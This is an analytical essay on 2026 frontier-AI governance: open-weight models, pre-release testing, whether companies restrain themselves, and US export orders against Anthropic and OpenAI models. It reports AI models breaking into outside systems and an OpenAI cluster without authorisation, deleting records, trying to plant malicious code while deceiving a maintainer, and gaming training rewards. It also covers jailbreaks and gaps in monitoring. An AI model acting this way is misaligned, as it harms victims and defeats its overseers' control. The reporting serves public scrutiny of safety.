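OpenAI's policy was moving closer to Anthropic's even as Altman stressed his differences with the company. In July OpenAI endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that lacked the six-monthly independent testing and civil penalties in a version Anthropic supported, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). By October OpenAI's lobbyists had backed a bipartisan House proposal to make leading developers admit embedded evaluators, as Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO* reports.

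### Companies that support both openness and testing

Most of the large signatories have also accepted some kind of safety check, though the checks vary greatly in strength.

| Company | Position on open weights | Position on safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed the letter; Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models | Signed the White House Accord |
| Microsoft | Organized and signed the letter | Signed the Paris Call; Nadella praised Hassabis's plan |
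| Nvidia | Signed the letter | Signed the White House Accord |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX, signed; Musk gave the letter his "full support" | Signed the White House Accord; Musk praised Hassabis's plan |
| Amazon | Signed the letter | Has its own safety framework |
| Mistral | Signed the letter | Signed the Paris Call |

Meta's conduct has been less consistent than Zuckerberg's essay. It had published the weights of its Llama models, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). The company then mixed open and closed releases for a year. On the day of the 2026 essay, it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches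 new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The timing was awkward because a Meta model had reportedly hacked another company days earlier (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

Microsoft takes a middle position. Nadella wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models* reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wants both, and used his first post on X to promote the letter. Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg were the executives who privately warned Trump about an industry standards body, so Musk and Huang's public support for openness matches what they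 told him. Amazon signed the letter and has also released an open-weight model, Ergo, which was the best American one in December by Sebastian Raschka's calculation.

Nearly all these companies stand to gain from open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run them and may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Startups want cheaper models. OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, may have signed because it doesn't want the government to decide which models companies can offer. These interests are a reason to give the signatures less weight, but they don't refute the arguments, just as Anthropic's interest in selling closed models doesn't refute its warnings.

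A company can consistently support both open weights and pre-release testing if it accepts that some open models will fail the tests. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but it is unclear whether a test result can demonstrate a harm or someone must first suffer it. In the first case, a tester could keep dangerous weights off the internet. In the second, the protection would come too late, because thousands of people may already have copies.

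Hassabis resolves the ambiguity most clearly. His compulsory tests would cover open-weight models, and models that failed could not be deployed in the United States. Google also signed the letter, so the two positions are compatible at Google, at least if the company follows his plan rather than its own softer one. Nadella and Musk praised the plan without saying whether they would accept a failed model being barred. OpenAI told Axios that it supports openness within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work.

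Amodei also supports testing open models. He wants testing to be compulsory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks the tests should settle whether open models are riskier. In his reply to the letter, which Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

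He also agrees with the signatories that open weights give customers more control and increase competition in at least some markets. He disputes their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a defense would take years. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on cyberattacks, because the defenders could act within hours, but it doesn't show that defenders could respond to a pandemic in time.

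### Why published weights strain every gate

An open-weight model is harder to test than a closed one because the tester can't rely on the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and fix weaknesses after launch. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer won't see how the model is used after that. If Heron can break into a water utility with its safeguards off, better safeguards might justify selling access to it, but not publishing its weights.

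The same test may therefore affect open and closed models differently. A gatekeeper who considered only a model's raw abilities would treat both kinds alike but would hold back many closed models that good safeguards could make acceptable. If the gatekeeper gave credit for safeguards, closed models would pass more often, and rival developers would call the test biased. Better training methods might narrow the difference. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open-weight models safer.

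Staged release is also difficult. A developer can offer an open model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with K3, but published the weights only 11 days after launch. The American government's voluntary program allows up to 30 days for testing. If a tester had begun work when K3 launched and found a serious danger on day 12, the weights would already have been public, and the tester could only have warned people.

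Once a model is published, most of a gatekeeper's remaining powers have little effect. A recall or a limit on access can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The letter's signatories accept this, writing that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". A gatekeeper could still order large cloud companies not to host the model, which would make one as big as K3 less convenient to use but would have little effect on one that fits on a laptop.

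The United States also has limited jurisdiction over foreign models. It can forbid American companies to use K3, but it can't require Moonshot to submit its next model for testing before publishing the weights. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China would have to agree. He thinks China might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

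The value of holding back a closed model depends on how soon an open one catches up. Raschka estimated the gap for December at about three months, based on general benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a longer gap in hacking, the ability that matters most for Heron. Both estimates can be right, because an open model can be nearly as good as closed ones overall but worse at hacking.

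If Epoch AI is right, restricting Heron to vetted security firms would give water utilities about half a year to fix their software before a model of similar ability became freely available. That would help a well-run utility but would be too short for one with old equipment and few engineers. It would also help little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. The gatekeepers that the American companies propose could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it, unless foreign developers of open models accepted the same limits.

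Blocking a release may also affect how far Chinese developers trail the American frontier. Amodei says large-scale distillation can bring them within a few months of it. If so, keeping Heron off the market would also delay its imitators.

### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Critics who warn of regulatory capture, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say that rules sold as safety measures would protect the companies that asked for them. Closed-model companies that warn Washington about open weights are an obvious target of this charge. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more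 narrowly that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

Supporters usually reply that the rules would spare small firms, and California's law, Anthropic's framework and Hassabis's plan all contain such exemptions. After Altman's Politico interview, Anthropic repeated that its proposals concern only the most advanced models. It also referred to an August exchange in which Amodei said the company tries very hard to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favor their smaller competitors.

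The exemptions address the simplest objection, that a startup with 20 employees would have to pay for audits designed for Google. They help a medium-sized challenger less. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company at California's threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.1%. The rules would be hardest on companies that had just grown large enough to threaten the leaders. A legislature could reduce this effect by increasing the duties gradually with revenue, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

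Exempt firms could also lose indirectly. A startup whose product runs on Meta's open model doesn't need a gatekeeper's approval itself. But if Meta's next model failed a test and was not released, the startup might have to buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps at a higher price. The 200 startups that wrote to the administration feared this kind of loss. Any gatekeeper with authority over open models could cause it, even an honest one blocking a dangerous model.

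Regulatory capture is more plausible when the companies that want a rule also control how it works. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and Anthropic would be one of the first companies it could punish. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning deserves more suspicion. Those three companies would help set the standards for pre-release testing, and if Congress later made them compulsory, Meta and xAI would have to meet requirements that their competitors had helped write.

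## Whether companies hold themselves back when it costs them

OpenAI's June blueprint and the White House Accord both let the developer make the final decision on a release. That is reasonable only if a developer will hold back a dangerous model even when doing so costs money or helps a rival. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back. Models from both companies also broke into other organizations' computers before anyone at the companies noticed.

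### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not sell it to the public. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix software flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. In early June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding the group to about 200 organizations.

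On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It is in the same class but has safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The Mythos models have stayed restricted for longer. Anthropic still limited access to a small set of vetted organizations when it introduced Mythos 5.1, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

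Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model because of the restriction. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, though the credits probably cost it less than their face value because it sets the price of its own service. The list price of Mythos Preview for partners was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written, two and a half times the price of Fable 5 in June.

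A shortage of computing power may have reduced what Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) reported that the company planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once supply caught up with demand. If Anthropic was just as short of capacity in April, it could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos Preview anyway. That doesn't show that it restricted the model because of the shortage.

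Anthropic made the decision at its own discretion, since its safety framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders could check part of its reasoning. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found the model a step up from earlier ones, so Anthropic's warnings about the danger were not just advertising. Checking whether the new safeguards were good enough was much harder. In late May Anthropic said that models this capable still needed stronger safeguards before general release, and about two weeks later it decided that it had them.

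### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI held back development as well as sales. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July obtained a limited amount of private data there and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

OpenAI first stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its results) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

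OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. The company voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so it was the first test of the company's promise to halt development at that level. OpenAI continued the training and tests that met the new security rules and paused a significant number of others.

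OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other protections for when the model fails to refuse, so the remaining 8.5% would not all have succeeded. A stricter gatekeeper might still have asked for a higher refusal rate, or for someone else to run the test.

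OpenAI described the cost as great but gave no total. Its most specific estimate is that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this expense continues after the pause. OpenAI had also accepted some delay in July, when it withdrew a well-liked unreleased model from internal use for more testing. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi called the withdrawal good news but thought it was bad news that such a step counted as good news.

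OpenAI paused without any public promise from Anthropic to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, as late as 14 August, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a company in OpenAI's position would have kept racing. But racing had become dangerous to OpenAI itself, because it had just lost control of its models, which had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

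Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, as well as some cyber evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this work had resumed by then. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the next day. If each company could have verified the other's pause as it happened, both might have felt able to wait longer.

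### What the companies failed to notice

OpenAI did not act on what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, although inside knowledge is the starting point of the case for leaving decisions with the developer. A team there saw a model reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May incident was, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. The company already monitored much of its frontier training but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

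Anthropic began looking for similar cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. In one incident, the model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident its first search had missed.

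Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also had trouble. In late July, it ran 122 tests on several companies' models, and in 10 of those tests the models took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

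| Tester and incident | Start of the break-in or unauthorized action | Discovery by the tester | Public disclosure by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | After 31 August |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

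AISI noticed fastest, but it had only 122 runs to watch. It had also deliberately given the models internet access without monitoring designed for the test, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved. A public agency can therefore make the same kind of error as a company, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had no model to sell when it decided how to describe what had happened.

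Anthropic's account of the incidents changed as it learned more. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models. In a later assessment, it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it had already released Mythos 5 to its vetted partners based on those tests.

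In October, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI replied that the findings had helped it strengthen its production safeguards and that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting them, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes. In March, a similar review by METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but none severely undermined the company's main claims about the risk of sabotage.

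### Share sales, staff and a resignation

Both companies planned to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to appear careful. TheWrap reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told the publication that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's "safety credibility" and that Amodei's September essay "reinforces the asset". A call for a slowdown could also lower Wall Street's expectations for how fast the company would advance. But Milanesi also called the plan's embedded evaluators a concrete proposal.

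Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the September calls were a safety pause or a strategic retreat. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. It contrasts the geneticists who agreed on limits to DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The Boeing case is also evidence against weak outside control, because the FAA certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

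On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said he would delay OpenAI's share sale. He told Fortune that, given what was happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The delay costs OpenAI something, because it postpones money the company could spend on computing power. It does not hold back any model, though it could relieve some of the pressure to release models quickly before a sale. But Altman would also have had a business reason to wait, since investors may pay less for a company whose models have just hacked someone.

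Restraint can still be valuable when the motive is commercial. If customers and investors pay more for a careful company, its interests match the public's, at least for the care they can see. The harder test is whether a company restrains itself when outsiders can't see it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Anthropic described both decisions in its post of 31 August, so it can hardly have made them for immediate publicity. But they did benefit it commercially, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product.

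The risk of losing employees can also push a company to be more careful. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left, along with two others who had led work on safety or on keeping the company to its mission. This supports Amodei's view that competition for staff can improve safety, although a company may respond by doing only enough to stop people resigning.

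The most prominent resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and accused them of caring more about beating each other than about safety, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The post received more than 100 million views overnight.

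Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, since he would have received his first shares after six, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies, so it is hard to explain his warning as an attempt to help OpenAI. His evidence about Anthropic's conduct is more limited than his post suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would have to later. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify continuing development. His account is useful evidence about the pressure inside Anthropic, but he did not report a case in which the company had overruled a warning.

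### What outsiders can learn from the record

Most of this history comes from the companies' own accounts. Suppose a tester at Heron's developer finds a worrying result and the company delays the launch by a month. If it never announced the original date, nobody outside learns of the delay. If the chief executive instead overrules the tester and Heron does no visible harm, outsiders don't learn of that either. The known cases are those that a company chose to announce or that an outside victim made hard to hide. They can't show how often companies hold back, or whether the true record is better or worse than the public one.

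They do show that a leading developer will accept a delay of several weeks without a legal order. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. Freedman was more cautious and told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. No company in these cases abandoned a finished model or let a rival keep a lasting lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic's postponement of its next main training run is a stronger test because it has no fixed end.

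The record is also uneven because OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their failures, which makes them look worse than a developer that publishes little. Google, Meta and xAI should not get credit for a shorter list of known incidents unless outsiders have had a similar chance to look for incidents at those companies.

Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps if their contracts let them disclose what they find. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR has wider access for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, initially set to last eight weeks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, so someone who saw a manager dismiss an early warning could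 report it.

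## What happened when the US government acted as gatekeeper in 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law on when a company may release a frontier model. The government used an export-control order for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI. This is the closest the US has come to testing the government as a gatekeeper, but officials were still writing the rules at the time.

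### Testing without a veto

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers given such a version of Heron would not have to get around its refusals before checking whether it can break into a water utility. The agreements let CAISI test models and encourage voluntary improvements, but they do not let it stop a release.

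CAISI was poorly prepared to take on more work. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as the Daily Signal reported, and NIST's director became acting head.

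The public also learned less about CAISI's work. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In a 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office raised the reported pause with two senior White House officials. The timing was unfortunate because the government was about to make its first decisions on whether the public could use a model.

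### An order that ruled out licensing

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares that draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allowed up to 30. The two were otherwise so similar that BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps prevailed on timing but lost the larger dispute.

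The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. They would write a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government early access to such a model and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model before everyone else. The government's 30 days of early access come before the release to these partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. The scheme would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

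The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. But it also preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws and gives nobody a right that a court can enforce. The statement on licensing therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from requiring a license under export law, and a company could not sue to enforce it.

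The administration presented the scheme as help with national defense. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasted industry cooperation with President Biden's "top-down" approach. The administration also said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted by Malik (2026) in *As OpenAI Heads For IPO, Sam Altman Says Trump’s AI Safety Order*. Altman posted that day that "the new EO gets the balance right."

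### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted defenders. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

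The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The concern behind the order came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that other companies had also given warnings, and that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic said the letter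 gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license without creating a public rule. The department regularly sends such letters to American firms that sell chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries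 such as China and Russia.

Both grounds required new readings of the law. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, only its weights or source code. It had also never counted using a model over the internet as an export. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led companies to believe that remote access to software was not an export, and all were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department didn't yet have that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's hacking ability gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner in the world on that basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

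On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions, published in Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 act, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who could decide to restore access, and by what criteria. An established gatekeeper would already have published answers to most of these questions.

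The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He did not mention Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after its removal.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the government's own specialists had not found the original safeguards weak.

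Anthropic also tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding. But if the finding is right, the ban did little to stop attackers from using this technique, because they could get the same help from another model.

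Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, while a jailbreak that let an amateur use Heron to break into a water utility would score high, even if it took an afternoon of prompting. A government gatekeeper could use the same scale, but it would need its own testers to check the scores because the companies benefit from low ones.

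The government also gained influence over later releases. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter of 30 June based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and significant computing power. These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them to a department that had just shut down its best product.

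### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch on 26 June. A source told Axios that this cooperation began before the action against Anthropic. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch, and OpenAI then released it to about 20 companies.

OpenAI described the arrangement more bluntly to its employees than to the public. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, describes the first customers as trusted partners whose participation OpenAI has "shared with the government". In a memo to employees quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

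In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the company's best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

Altman had praised the executive order 24 days earlier. The two statements are partly consistent, because the order was voluntary and set a limit on early access, whereas no published rule limited how long the restrictions on GPT-5.6 could last. But the order already provided for officials to help choose the first customers, which Altman had approved of in principle. OpenAI objected once officials were vetting each name on a short list. The company seems to accept a brief, shared preview but not an open-ended government veto over its customers. This position fits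 its June blueprint.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Export-control order | Export-control order | Request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Customers with access under the restriction | None | None for two weeks, then more than 100 US institutions | About 20 companies at launch |
| Published criteria for lifting it | None | None | None |

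The request had no legal force of its own, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce act against a company whose model worried it. It is hard to judge whether the restriction was necessary. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, could identify flaws in two web browsers but could not build a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company still thought the jump in ability justified a phased release. It agreed with officials that caution was needed, but not about who should choose the customers.

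### A rulebook that few people have seen

OpenAI had hoped the order would lead to a repeatable process for future releases. The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

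Officials briefed a group of companies on 4 August. Semafor pointed out that a company that was not invited would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not read. Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials, rather than a single agency, conduct the review. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

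The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Developers can therefore release these models without a review, even though they are the only kind that can never be withdrawn. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some makers of open models were also unhappy, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

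Under one reported rule, the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use it. If so, the rule goes further in restricting internal use than most of the companies' proposals, but it would apply only once the developer had submitted a nearly finished model.

Groups that rarely agree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted oversight in a civilian agency where people could see and question it. On 9 September, 28 organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter,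 published by ARI (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but argued that Congress needed to see the requirements to write a law and that sharing them only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller labs.

The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of documents through a records request and lawsuit. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the result "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

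On 4 October, a few days after the White House Accord, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should have in overseeing AI. The task force will also consider how the government could respond to AI incidents using its existing powers, which could include the export controls that Commerce used in June.

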